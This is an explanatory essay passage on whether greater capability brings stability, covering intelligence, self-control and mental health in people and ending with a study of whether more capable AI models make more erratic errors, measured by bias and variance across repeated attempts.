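Researchers have done something close to this within one species. *The Relationship between Personality Dimensions and Resiliency to Environmental Stress* describes orange-winged Amazon parrots that lost the toys and other enrichment in their cages and later got them back. During the deprivation, they spent more of their active time preening and their feathers deteriorated. Afterwards, preening returned to about its original level, but the feathers were still in worse condition. Whether the parrots had recovered therefore depends on what researchers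 measure, and perhaps on how long they wait, since a bird has to grow new feathers to replace damaged ones.

If the experiment were extended to many species, it would be hard to make the disturbance equal, because losing the same toys may matter more to a clever parrot than to a less clever one. A researcher could adjust the disturbance until each species was equally disrupted, then compare how well they recovered. If large-brained species recovered less well even after returning to suitable surroundings, that would be evidence of a general weakness.

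## Intelligence, self-control and mental disorder in people

More intelligent people tend to have slightly better self-control, and most mental disorders appear to be no more common among them. Bipolar disorder may be an exception. Some of the studies cover hundreds of thousands of people, but their results depend on who took part and how they answered questionnaires.

### Choosing to wait

Psychologists test patience in people much as they test it in jays, but with money instead of food. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Delaying Gratification is Smart* gives the example of a choice between $1,000 now and $4,000 in ten years. Waiting is like earning about 15% interest a year. Someone who takes the $1,000 values the later sum at less than a quarter of its face value. Psychologists call this loss of value over time *delay discounting* and use it to measure self-control.

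*Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined the results of 24 studies. More intelligent people tended to discount later rewards less, with an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting. Intelligence, as these tests measure it, therefore accounts for about 5% (0.23²) of the differences in patience. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average intelligence are more patient than average, compared with 43% of people with below-average intelligence.

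The link between intelligence and self-control also seems to hold for children and for rewards other than money. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports a correlation of 0.29 in an early study that offered children sweets.

Some of this small correlation may not reflect self-control. A person who can work out the 15% interest has a better reason to wait than someone who can't, even if both resist temptation equally well. A person who can't pay this month's rent may be sensible to take the $1,000 now.

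The argument from shared mental resources predicts a weak positive link. It also implies that people with more working memory should be more patient, but the evidence for this is less clear. *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence* describes mixed findings on whether discounting is related to working memory and the ability to suppress a habitual response.

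### Childhood self-control and adult life

*A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) tested whether self-control helps predict how people's lives turn out after accounting for intelligence. The study covered about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Teachers, parents, trained observers and the children themselves rated how readily each child became frustrated, gave up on tasks or acted without thinking.

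By age 32, those who had scored low for self-control as children had worse physical health and more money problems. They were also more likely to depend on drugs, alcohol or tobacco, and to have a criminal conviction. According to Duke University's factsheet, these differences remained after accounting for IQ and social class. Outcomes differed across the whole range of scores, so even children with fairly good self-control did less well than those with very good self-control.

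Part of the explanation was that children with low self-control made more harmful mistakes as teenagers, such as starting to smoke or leaving school without qualifications. But those who avoided these mistakes still did worse than their peers. The researchers also looked at about 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely to be smoking, struggling at school and behaving antisocially at 12. Things the twins share, such as their parents' income, can't explain this difference, but genetic differences could, because non-identical twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people.

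Childhood self-control can predict adult unemployment about as well as intelligence does. *Childhood Self-Control and Unemployment Throughout the Life Span* followed thousands of British children into middle age and controlled for intelligence, gender and social class. An increase of one standard deviation in self-control, enough to move an average child into roughly the top sixth, predicted a drop of 2.6 percentage points in the probability of being unemployed at 23. The same increase in intelligence predicted a drop of 2.8 points. At 42, the drops were 0.9 points for self-control and 0.5 for intelligence.

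However, "self-control" in the Dunedin study means much more than a willingness to wait for money. Duckworth observes in *The significance of self-control* that Moffitt and colleagues use the term as a synonym for conscientiousness, a large family of personality traits. The ratings also overlap with general bad behaviour. When researchers adjust for childhood conduct problems as well as IQ, many of the links with adult outcomes can shrink or disappear. The results are good evidence that something distinct from intelligence helps people run their lives, but weaker evidence that it is the ability to hold back an impulse.

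### Mental disorders in the UK Biobank

Mental disorders affect stability in different ways. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is partly a failure of repair, because the person has not recovered from a terrible event. Bipolar disorder makes people less consistent, as their mood and energy swing between extremes. A person with an anxiety disorder may still be consistent enough to hold down a job and keep every promise.

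Besides anxiety and PTSD, Williams and colleagues compared several other disorders in the high-scoring and average groups of their UK Biobank study:

| Disorder | High scorers compared with average scorers |
|---|---|
| General anxiety | 31% lower odds |
| PTSD | 33% lower odds |
| Depression | No significant difference |
| Bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, obsessive–compulsive disorder, social anxiety, eating disorders | No significant difference, but too few cases to be sure |

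Odds are not quite the same as percentages. If 10% of average scorers had general anxiety, 31% lower odds would mean that about 7% of high scorers had it.

No mental disorder was significantly more common among the high scorers. They were more likely to have tried cannabis, but no more likely to have used it over 100 times, which fits curiosity better than a lack of self-control. The 9,291 people who scored more than two standard deviations below average had more PTSD and felt more isolated than average scorers, so the benefits of intelligence are not limited to the top of the range.

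High scorers may have had less PTSD because they had less trauma to recover from, rather than because they recovered better. They had 10% lower odds of having lived through a catastrophic trauma, which could by itself account for a drop of about 10% in PTSD, but not 33%. They also had 38% lower odds of childhood abuse, which may leave people more vulnerable to later trauma. Abuse may also harm a child's intellectual development, so a bad childhood could cause both a low score and PTSD, even if intelligence protects no one. A similar problem affects the other disorders, because participants joined the Biobank between the ages of 40 and 69, when a long illness could already have lowered their scores.

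### Who joins a study

UK Biobank participants are volunteers, who are healthier, live in less deprived areas and score higher on intelligence tests than the general population. Williams and colleagues used census data to base the cut-off for the high group on the British population instead of on the volunteers. About 6% of the sample were in this group, compared with an expected 2% or so of the general population. The adjustment makes the high scorers' label accurate, but does not make them typical of intelligent people in general.

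Williams and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because they defined each disorder in the same way for both groups. That is true if illness discourages both groups equally from volunteering. Suppose that 10% of people in each group have a disorder and that 6% of healthy people volunteer. If 3% of ill people with average intelligence volunteer but only 2% of ill people with high intelligence do, then 5.3% of the average volunteers and 3.6% of the highly intelligent ones will have the disorder. High intelligence would seem to lower the odds of disorder by a third, even though it has no effect. If ill people with high intelligence were more likely to volunteer than ill people with average intelligence, the bias would hide a real benefit. Nobody has shown that either pattern occurred.

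Selection is a much bigger problem in the study of American Mensa members. According to Clearer Thinking, Karpinski and colleagues (2018) compared members with national averages and found more signs of mood and anxiety disorders, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autism. All Mensa members have taken an intelligence test, unlike most of the people included in the national averages.

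This difference can create a "tortured genius" pattern even if intelligent people are healthier than average. Suppose an anxiety disorder affects 10% of the population but only 7% of very intelligent people. If 30% of people with the disorder take an intelligence test but only 10% of people without it do, about 18% of the very intelligent people who get tested will have it. A society that recruits from them would report nearly twice the national rate.

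Fries and colleagues (2022) found that members of a high-IQ society had some specific health problems, but they acknowledge that the cause may be who joins such a society rather than high IQ itself. *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels* (Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko, 2025) reports that some studies have found worse mental health in teenagers formally identified as gifted than in equally gifted classmates who had not been identified. Either troubled children are more likely to be tested, or the label itself does harm.

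The popular belief that gifted children are more anxious than others is much stronger than the evidence for it. Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023), in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, mention a French survey in which 96% of respondents held this belief, but the respondents came from a Facebook group about giftedness and were not a random sample. In one of the larger studies the paper reviews, 584 gifted young people scored lower for anxiety than 4,923 others. Most studies of depression found no difference between gifted children and others. There was some evidence that gifted children set themselves higher standards, but not that they worried more about falling short of them.

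### Is there a downturn at the very top?

Even if intelligent people have better mental health on average, the most intelligent could have worse mental health than people slightly less intelligent than them. A comparison between two large groups can miss this. For example, mental health might improve up to an IQ of 135 and then decline, while people at every IQ above 130 remained healthier than average.

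Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for such turning points in several large groups whose ability researchers had measured in youth. They found "no support for any downside to higher ability". Nearly all the curves they detected were tiny or failed to reappear in other groups. Czerwiński and colleagues object that Brown and colleagues dismissed curves that explained less than 1% of the differences between people. A downturn that affects only a few people can't explain much of the variation in a whole population. If the top 2% scored half a standard deviation worse than the general trend predicted, the shortfall would account for at most 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5² ≈ 0.5% of the variation, so a researcher using the 1% threshold would dismiss it even though it mattered a good deal to those people.

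Czerwiński and colleagues then looked for a downturn themselves in two American surveys with a total of almost 15,000 participants, and at first seemed to find one. Depression scores fell as intelligence rose, but began to rise again at an IQ of about 132 in men and 126 in women. On a different questionnaire, women's distress began to rise at an IQ of about 123, and men's stopped falling at about 115.

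But both questionnaires worked less well for more intelligent people. The questions about feeling sad or sleeping badly had lower loadings at higher levels of intelligence, so the answers followed the person's underlying mental health less closely. This happened with most of the seven questions on the depression questionnaire. Scientific American's *Depression scales may not work the same for highly intelligent people* (2026) quotes a researcher at New York University who compares the problem to measuring height with a ruler made of Silly Putty.

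A falling loading can produce a downturn where none exists. In an invented example, depression falls steadily as IQ rises, and a depression level of zero is the average for someone with an IQ of 100. The score on a question is the depression level multiplied by the loading.

| IQ | Actual depression | Loading | Score on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 115 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
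| 130 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| 145 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

The people with an IQ of 145 are the least depressed, but they score worse than those with an IQ of 130 because the question barely measures depression at that level. If very intelligent people really were more depressed, a question with a low loading would instead hide most of the difference.

Nobody knows why the loadings fall. Very intelligent people may interpret the questions differently, or depression may feel different to them. The finding comes from only two short questionnaires in one country. The samples at the extremes were small, but the loadings fell fairly steadily across the whole range. Scientific American reports that Czerwiński's team has since seen similar results for loneliness.

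The problem also affects studies that found no downturn. Brown and colleagues used the same two surveys, and Williams and colleagues relied partly on questionnaires. It is therefore less certain that intelligent people are less anxious than the size of the Biobank suggests, but the evidence does not come only from questionnaires. Czerwiński and colleagues cite a Swedish study of hospital admissions for mental disorders among the research linking intelligence to better mental health.

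### Bipolar disorder

The best evidence for a downturn concerns bipolar disorder. Czerwiński and colleagues cite a 2012 study of more than a million Swedish men in which the usual link between intelligence and better mental health reversed at high levels of intelligence. The sample was representative, so it avoids the problems with Mensa samples, but it included no women. The Biobank sample included too few people with bipolar disorder to contradict this finding.

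Genetic studies make the picture more complicated. A genetic correlation measures whether the genetic variants that raise one trait also tend to raise another, on a scale from −1 to 1. Hagenaars, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Shared genetic aetiology between cognitive functions and physical and mental health*, calculated these correlations using DNA from about 112,000 people in the UK Biobank:

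| Condition | Having a degree | Verbal and numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Autism | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The genetic variants linked to bipolar disorder tend to go with slightly worse reasoning but more education. If the disorder were a side effect of intelligence, they should go with better reasoning. Richards, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Shared and Nonshared Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder Alleles on Cognition*, found the same pattern in people who had neither schizophrenia nor bipolar disorder. A genetic risk of bipolar disorder one standard deviation above average went with a *g* score 0.035 standard deviations lower, or about half an IQ point, but with more years in education.

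Richards and colleagues infer that some of the variants help people do well in education through traits other than intelligence. They do not identify these traits, but ambition or energy are plausible candidates. This might partly explain bipolar disorder's reputation as an illness of brilliant people, since qualifications are easier to notice than scores on a reasoning test.

The Swedish and genetic findings can both be right. A genetic correlation describes the trend across a whole population, so it could be slightly negative even if the risk rose among the most intelligent few percent. It can also average over variants with opposing effects. Richards and colleagues describe an earlier study in which most of the variants that affected both bipolar disorder and intelligence were associated with better cognition. They also found that variants favouring bipolar disorder over schizophrenia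 were associated with a higher *g*, though the effect was only about a tenth of an IQ point.

### Trade-offs and failures

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes trade-offs, which come with some benefit, from failures, which are bad qualities "with no counterbalancing advantages". For example, a sports car's high fuel use is a trade-off because it comes with a powerful engine, while a flat tyre is a failure.

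The two kinds of disorder would have opposite effects on the relation between intelligence and stability. Harmful mutations that disrupt the brain in general would lower intelligence and raise the risk of disorder, so intelligent people would be more stable on average. Variants that raise intelligence but also make the mind more fragile would make intelligent people less stable. Both could exist at once, and a study of the whole population would measure only their combined effect.

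Schizophrenia looks more like a failure on the genetic evidence, because the variants associated with it are also associated with clearly worse reasoning. Autism looks more like a trade-off, as the hypothesis about fast-evolving neurons would predict. Bipolar disorder may be a trade-off with traits that help people complete university rather than with intelligence itself. These interpretations are tentative. For example, educated parents may be more likely to obtain an autism diagnosis for their child, which would make variants linked to education look like variants for autism.

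Alexander gives low intelligence as an example of a failure, and some of his readers disagreed. One argued that very intelligent people are badly suited to monotonous but necessary work. Another recalled a story about a wartime machine shop that preferred slow learners for tightening bolts, because quicker ones got bored and left. These are anecdotes, and boredom is not a disorder, but they show that whether a trait is a trade-off depends on the environment. A restless person may struggle on an assembly line but not in a laboratory, just as a clever parrot may suffer in a cage but thrive in a new country.

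### What would settle the dispute

A better study of highly intelligent people would test a whole population instead of volunteers, in childhood or youth, before most disorders begin. It would treat intelligence as a continuous scale, so that it could detect a downturn within the high group, and it would use measures that work equally well at every level of intelligence. Scientific American mentions two possible measures: tracking people's sleep and activity electronically, and asking them at random moments how they feel.

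The hardest part is finding enough people with very high IQs. In a population of a million, about 22,750 people have an IQ above 130, but only about 1,350 have one above 145. If 1% of the population has bipolar disorder, we would expect 13 or 14 cases among those above 145. Even if an IQ that high raised the risk by half, there would be only about 20 cases, and there would be a 6% or so chance of seeing at least that many if it didn't raise the risk at all. Researchers would probably have to combine records from several countries.

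If hospital records and sleep data from such a study showed more disorder above some level of intelligence, the idea of the tortured genius would have real support. If the increase appeared only in questionnaires, the questionnaires themselves would be the more likely cause.

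## Whether more intelligent people judge their own thinking better

People usually have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. If intelligent people are better at noticing their own mistakes, they should also be better at correcting them, which would support the view that capability brings stability. But Stanovich's distinction between the algorithmic and the reflective mind suggests that solving a problem and knowing whether one has solved it may be different skills.

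### Separating monitoring from performance

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 quiz questions and get 80 right. Each feels sure of 75 answers, but 5 of Anna's 75 are wrong and 15 of Ben's are. If each rechecks the other 25 answers, Anna will look again at 15 of her 20 mistakes and Ben at only 5 of his.

Anna and Ben have the same *confidence level*, which is a person's overall confidence. They differ in *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ben has none, because he is sure of three-quarters of his right answers and three-quarters of his wrong ones.

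Sensitivity is hard to compare between people of different ability. As Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain, it rises with performance on the task itself. The reason comes from signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a response to evidence that varies randomly from one trial to the next. In a typical experiment, people say which of two boxes contains more dots. Their ability to tell the boxes apart is

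*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is how often they choose the first box when it has more dots, *F* is how often they choose it when it has fewer, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who is right 69% of the time, whichever box has more dots, has a *d*′ of 1. Someone who is right 84% of the time has a *d*′ of 2.

The table compares two ideal observers, who use all their evidence when judging their own answers. Both feel sure whenever the evidence is stronger than the same fixed threshold.

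| | Weaker observer (*d*′ = 1) | Stronger observer (*d*′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 69% | 84% |
| Feels sure when right | 45% | 59% |
| Feels sure when wrong | 22% | 14% |

Both observers judge their own answers perfectly given what they saw, but the stronger observer's confidence is much more informative because strong evidence for the wrong box is rarer when the task is easier.

Maniscalco and Lau devised meta-*d*′ to remove this advantage. It is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. *Metacognitive efficiency* is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. Both observers in the table score 1. A person scores 0.5 if their *d*′ is 2 but their ratings are only as informative as the weaker observer's. People can score above 1, for example when they answer in a hurry and realise a moment later that they were wrong.

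### Intelligence and metacognitive efficiency

In *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, Palmer, David and Fleming (2014) gave adults aged 18 to 84 a visual task and a test of memory for words. The visual task became harder after two right answers in a row and easier after every mistake, which kept people close to 70% correct. The correlation between IQ and metacognitive efficiency was 0.12 on the visual task and 0.11 on the memory task, and neither was statistically significant.

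The first figure comes from only 33 people and the second from 27. For the first, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.45. That range includes zero, but also correlations stronger than the one between intelligence and patience. Palmer and colleagues note that earlier studies of younger adults had not found a correlation either.

People who remembered stories better did have higher efficiency on the word-memory task, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. These samples were just as small, but the results suggest that monitoring could improve with skill in a particular area rather than with general intelligence.

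Studies of ageing can help show whether efficiency and ability are separate, because age might change one without the other. Filippi, Ceccolini and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function*, tested 330 people aged 7 to 80. Executive function, measured with tests of planning and of ignoring misleading information, was best in young adults and much worse in older ones. Efficiency was best in middle age and was preserved in old age, and a factor analysis assigned the two abilities to different factors. But Palmer and colleagues found that visual efficiency fell with age, with a correlation of −0.38, so the evidence is inconsistent. Both studies also compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew older.

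Some people seem to be better than others at monitoring their own thinking across different tasks. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compared four tasks and found that metacognitive efficiency was correlated in five of the six pairs. In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, the correlation between metacognitive efficiency on visual and memory tasks was 0.31 among 96 people. However, a general ability to monitor one's own thinking need not be the same as the *g* factor.

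*Metacognitive and Non-Metacognitive Processes in Arithmetic Performance* reports that some studies find a clear link between intelligence and metacognition, that others find little or none, and that the measures vary. Some researchers use questionnaires about thinking habits, but *Students With High Metacognition Are Favourable Towards Individualism When Anxious* reports that these predict academic performance less well than methods that follow people's thinking while they work.

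*Absence without leave or leave without absence* points out that participants usually earn nothing for rating their confidence accurately, so a low efficiency score may partly reflect a lack of effort. If intelligent people also try harder in experiments, they could score higher without having better insight.

### Confidence and mental health

A person can be good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones and still be overconfident or underconfident overall. Rouault, Seow and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Psychiatric Symptom Dimensions Are Associated With Dissociable Shifts in Metacognition*, which reports two online experiments with 995 adults in total. Each participant made 210 judgements about boxes of dots, rated their confidence in each judgement, and filled in mental health questionnaires.

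In the first experiment, IQ was unrelated to confidence level. Even accuracy on the task accounted for only 3.2% of the differences in confidence between people.

In the second experiment, the researchers kept everyone's accuracy about equal and reduced 209 questionnaire items to three groups of symptoms. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident, while people with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more confident. The two effects were about the same size. Neither group of symptoms was related to accuracy.

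Efficiency showed the opposite pattern. It was slightly higher in people with more anxiety and depression and slightly lower in people with more compulsive symptoms. But these results were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so they may be due to chance. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* later reproduced the findings on confidence, though in that study the more compulsive people were also less accurate.

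The questionnaires do not diagnose disorders, so the results may not apply to patients. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (Hohendorf and Bauer, 2023) reviewed 20 studies and found lower sensitivity in people with symptoms related to psychosis, but no significant difference for other symptoms. Since sensitivity depends partly on performance, these people could have scored lower partly because they did worse on the tasks.

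People tend to recheck only what they doubt, so their level of confidence affects whether they correct their mistakes. An overconfident person may feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but still feel too sure of both to check either. An underconfident person may waste hours checking work that was fine. If IQ is unrelated to confidence level, higher intelligence doesn't protect people from either problem.

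### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

In many studies, the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. The psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger explained this by proposing that people who lack a skill also lack the insight to notice. If so, more able people should judge their own thinking better.

But the same pattern can appear when everyone has equal insight. In an invented example, people estimate their own IQ by a rule that is the same for all of them, apart from random error:

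estimate = 110 + 0.3 × (IQ − 100).

| IQ | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 104 | +24 |
| 100 | 110 | +10 |
| 120 | 116 | −4 |

Two ordinary effects produce these errors. The average person's estimate is 10 points too high because most people think they are better than average. Estimates rise by only 0.3 points for each point of IQ because people know their own IQ only roughly. When two measures are loosely related, people with an extreme score on one tend to have a less extreme score on the other, a pattern called regression to the mean.

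Someone with an IQ of 80 who guesses 104 is still badly wrong, but the overestimate isn't evidence of unusually poor insight. If low scorers had less insight, their guesses should be more scattered around the average guess for their level.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for this extra scatter and found about the same amount of scatter at every level of intelligence. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected that they had converted people's self-ratings to IQ points on a scale with equal steps. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds about 4 IQ points, but from the 88th to the 98th adds about 13, so the choice of scale could hide differences in scatter. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* repeated the analysis with the scale Hiller recommended and again found no support for the double burden.

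Dunning and Kruger knew about both statistical effects. Skepchick's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2020) reports that they thought their effect was too large for these to explain, partly because training people had changed the results. Training is a better test than comparing groups because it changes skill directly, but a change in self-estimates after training doesn't prove that poor insight caused the original overestimation.

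Measures of metacognition allow a more direct test. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes an analysis of movement and memory tasks in which less skilled people had poorer insight, but this did not seem to be why they overestimated themselves. The paper then examined a more intellectual task, and its subtitle calls the result an "empirical refutation" of the double-burden explanation. Skill and insight may therefore go together on a particular task, even though the best-known evidence for the link is weak.

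### Seeing bias in other people

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that people with higher cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot and, if anything, had a larger one.

This does not mean that intelligent people are more biased. West and colleagues say that most biases are weaker in people with higher ability. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, criticises a magazine article for concluding that intelligent people are more biased.

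An intelligent person who claims to be less biased than average might therefore be correct. But in the blind-spot study, people with higher ability generally did no better on the tests of bias, so they had little reason to think themselves less prone to those particular biases than other people. A person can also know that they are as fallible as everyone else without knowing which of their conclusions are wrong, and West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

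### Numeracy and political bias

A stronger claim is that able people use their ability to defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this by asking 1,111 American adults to interpret a table of invented results. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example about gun control:

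| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. Many people instead conclude that gun control increased crime, because they see that 223 is the largest number. Kahan and colleagues gave some people a version with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. Others saw the same numbers as results for a skin cream. Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer.

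People who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream problem, whatever their politics. On gun control, they were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among people who were worse with numbers, this gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people who are good with numbers can find the mistake in the quick answer, but do the harder calculation only if they dislike that answer.

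The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points. It might also arise without people trying to protect a political identity, because a person with good reasons to believe that gun control works might sensibly distrust a table that contradicts that belief.

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the result. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* counts one of the mixed results as a failure, so the tally depends partly on judgement. A 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether one early failure was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters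 also argued that small, unrepresentative samples could explain the failures.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed a study to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original researchers agreed it was representative enough, and tested them on five political topics. People were about 9 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. Greater numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control alone, the political bias was larger among less numerate people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

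This is the best evidence on the question, and it counts against the claim that ability makes political bias worse. But ability did not remove the bias. The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was about as large among the most numerate people as among the least.

Monitoring one's own thinking well may do more than numeracy to limit polarisation. *Contested science* found that people whose confidence better distinguished their correct from incorrect interpretations of evidence were less likely to polarise. This is a measure of sensitivity, so the result may partly reflect skill at interpreting evidence.

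### From noticing errors to correcting them

In everyday life, a person's sensitivity may matter more than their efficiency. Suppose the two ideal observers each answer 100 questions and recheck every answer they are unsure of. The weaker one rechecks 62 answers and misses 7 of 31 errors. The stronger one rechecks 48 and misses 2 of 16. An intelligent person should therefore catch a larger share of their mistakes than other people doing the same work, even if their efficiency is no higher. They would lose this advantage if they took on work hard enough that they made as many mistakes as everyone else.

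Intelligence probably raises sensitivity indirectly, by making a given task easier. It has no clear effect on confidence level and does not shrink the bias blind spot. It is still uncertain whether intelligence raises efficiency, because the direct estimates come from small samples.

The experiments by Palmer, Filippi and Rouault and their colleagues also did not let people change their answers, so they measured how well people monitored their thinking but not how well they corrected it. A better study would give participants a full intelligence test and then a series of reasoning problems, adjusting the difficulty so that everyone got the same share right. The researchers would pay participants for accurate confidence ratings and let them revise a limited number of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.12, they would need about 540 people. They should also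 score the choice of answers to revise separately from the revisions themselves, because intelligent people might be no better at finding their mistakes but much better at fixing the ones they find.

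## Whether the failures of more capable AI models are more erratic

Researchers can ask an AI model the same question thirty times without the model remembering its earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. If the model makes the same mistake every time, it has probably learned something false. If its answers keep changing, its mistakes are more like slips. The hot mess theory predicts that slips will make up a growing share of failures as models become more capable. Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested this prediction in summer 2025.

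### Bias and variance

Suppose a kitchen scale weighs a 1,000 g bag of flour three times and reads 1,008, 1,010 and 1,012 g. The average reading is 10 g too high, and this consistent error is the scale's bias. The readings also scatter around their own average. The average squared distance from it, called the variance, is about 2.7. The average squared error is 102.7, which is 10² + 2.7. In general,

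error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when a model's errors never vary, to 1, when all of the error comes from variance. For the scale it is about 0.03, because nearly all of the error is the same each time.

This ratio can rise while a model gets better in every respect, as two invented models show:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
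|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Larger | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The larger model's answers vary half as much as the small model's. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias² is even lower, at a sixth of the small model's.

On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence can also rise because a model has learned to answer a hard question some of the time. Suppose a model always picks either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. Under the Brier score, one of the error measures in the study, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of attempts it gets right. A model that is always wrong has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that is right half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5.

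### Models and tasks

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes from the Chinese company Alibaba. All of them can reason in writing before they answer. Hägele and colleagues gave them three kinds of task:

- *Multiple-choice questions* on advanced science (a benchmark called GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).
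- *Programming*, in which a model repairs real faults in software and automatic tests check the result (SWE-bench).
- *Safety questions*, which ask, for example, how the model feels about being switched off or having its goals changed.

The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. If a model rates two answers as equally likely, it might pick one at random, and its uncertainty would look like erratic behavior. They therefore also let Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini give a probability for each answer, so that an uncertain model could give "50% A, 50% B" every time. The results followed the same pattern with and without this option.

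### Longer reasoning

On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. These questions were also harder, so difficulty could have caused both the long reasoning and the erratic errors. To check, Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more erratic. The same was true of programming attempts that took more actions.

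This does not prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors. A model may write more because it is already confused. This explanation is supported by what happened when the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning: accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen.

The finding also concerns tasks more than capability. Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at any given length of reasoning, although the larger ones made fewer mistakes. Capability might still matter indirectly, because people give longer tasks to more capable models.

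### Larger models

To study the effect of model size directly, the researchers grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the study reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their errors were also less erratic than those of smaller models. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

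Larger models could produce this pattern just by knowing more. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to each of ten hard questions, while a large one gets each right half the time. The small model's error-incoherence is 0 and the large model's is 0.5. On ten easy questions, suppose the small model gets each of nine right half the time and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth, so its error-incoherence is 0.41. If the large model always gets those nine right and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth, its error-incoherence is 0. Real models also switch between different wrong answers, so this can't be the whole explanation, but rising error-incoherence on hard questions may be a sign of partial success.

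The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

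This experiment measured a different kind of variation from the others. The models always chose the most likely next digit, so they would have taken the same path every time from the same starting point. The variance came from the 4,096 different starting points, so it shows how unevenly a model performed across versions of a problem, not whether it would behave differently if it tried the same version again.

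### Averaging several attempts

Unlike consistent errors, erratic ones partly cancel out when answers are averaged. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

In the invented example above, the larger model has a bias² of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10. Averaging ten of its answers would cut the variance to 0.01, the total error from 0.15 to 0.06, and the error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.17. Averaging more answers would reduce the error further, but never below the bias² of 0.05.

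A developer with enough computing power can therefore make a model's answers steadier without making the model more capable. This works less well for agents that act in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged the way sales estimates can.

### Objections to the study

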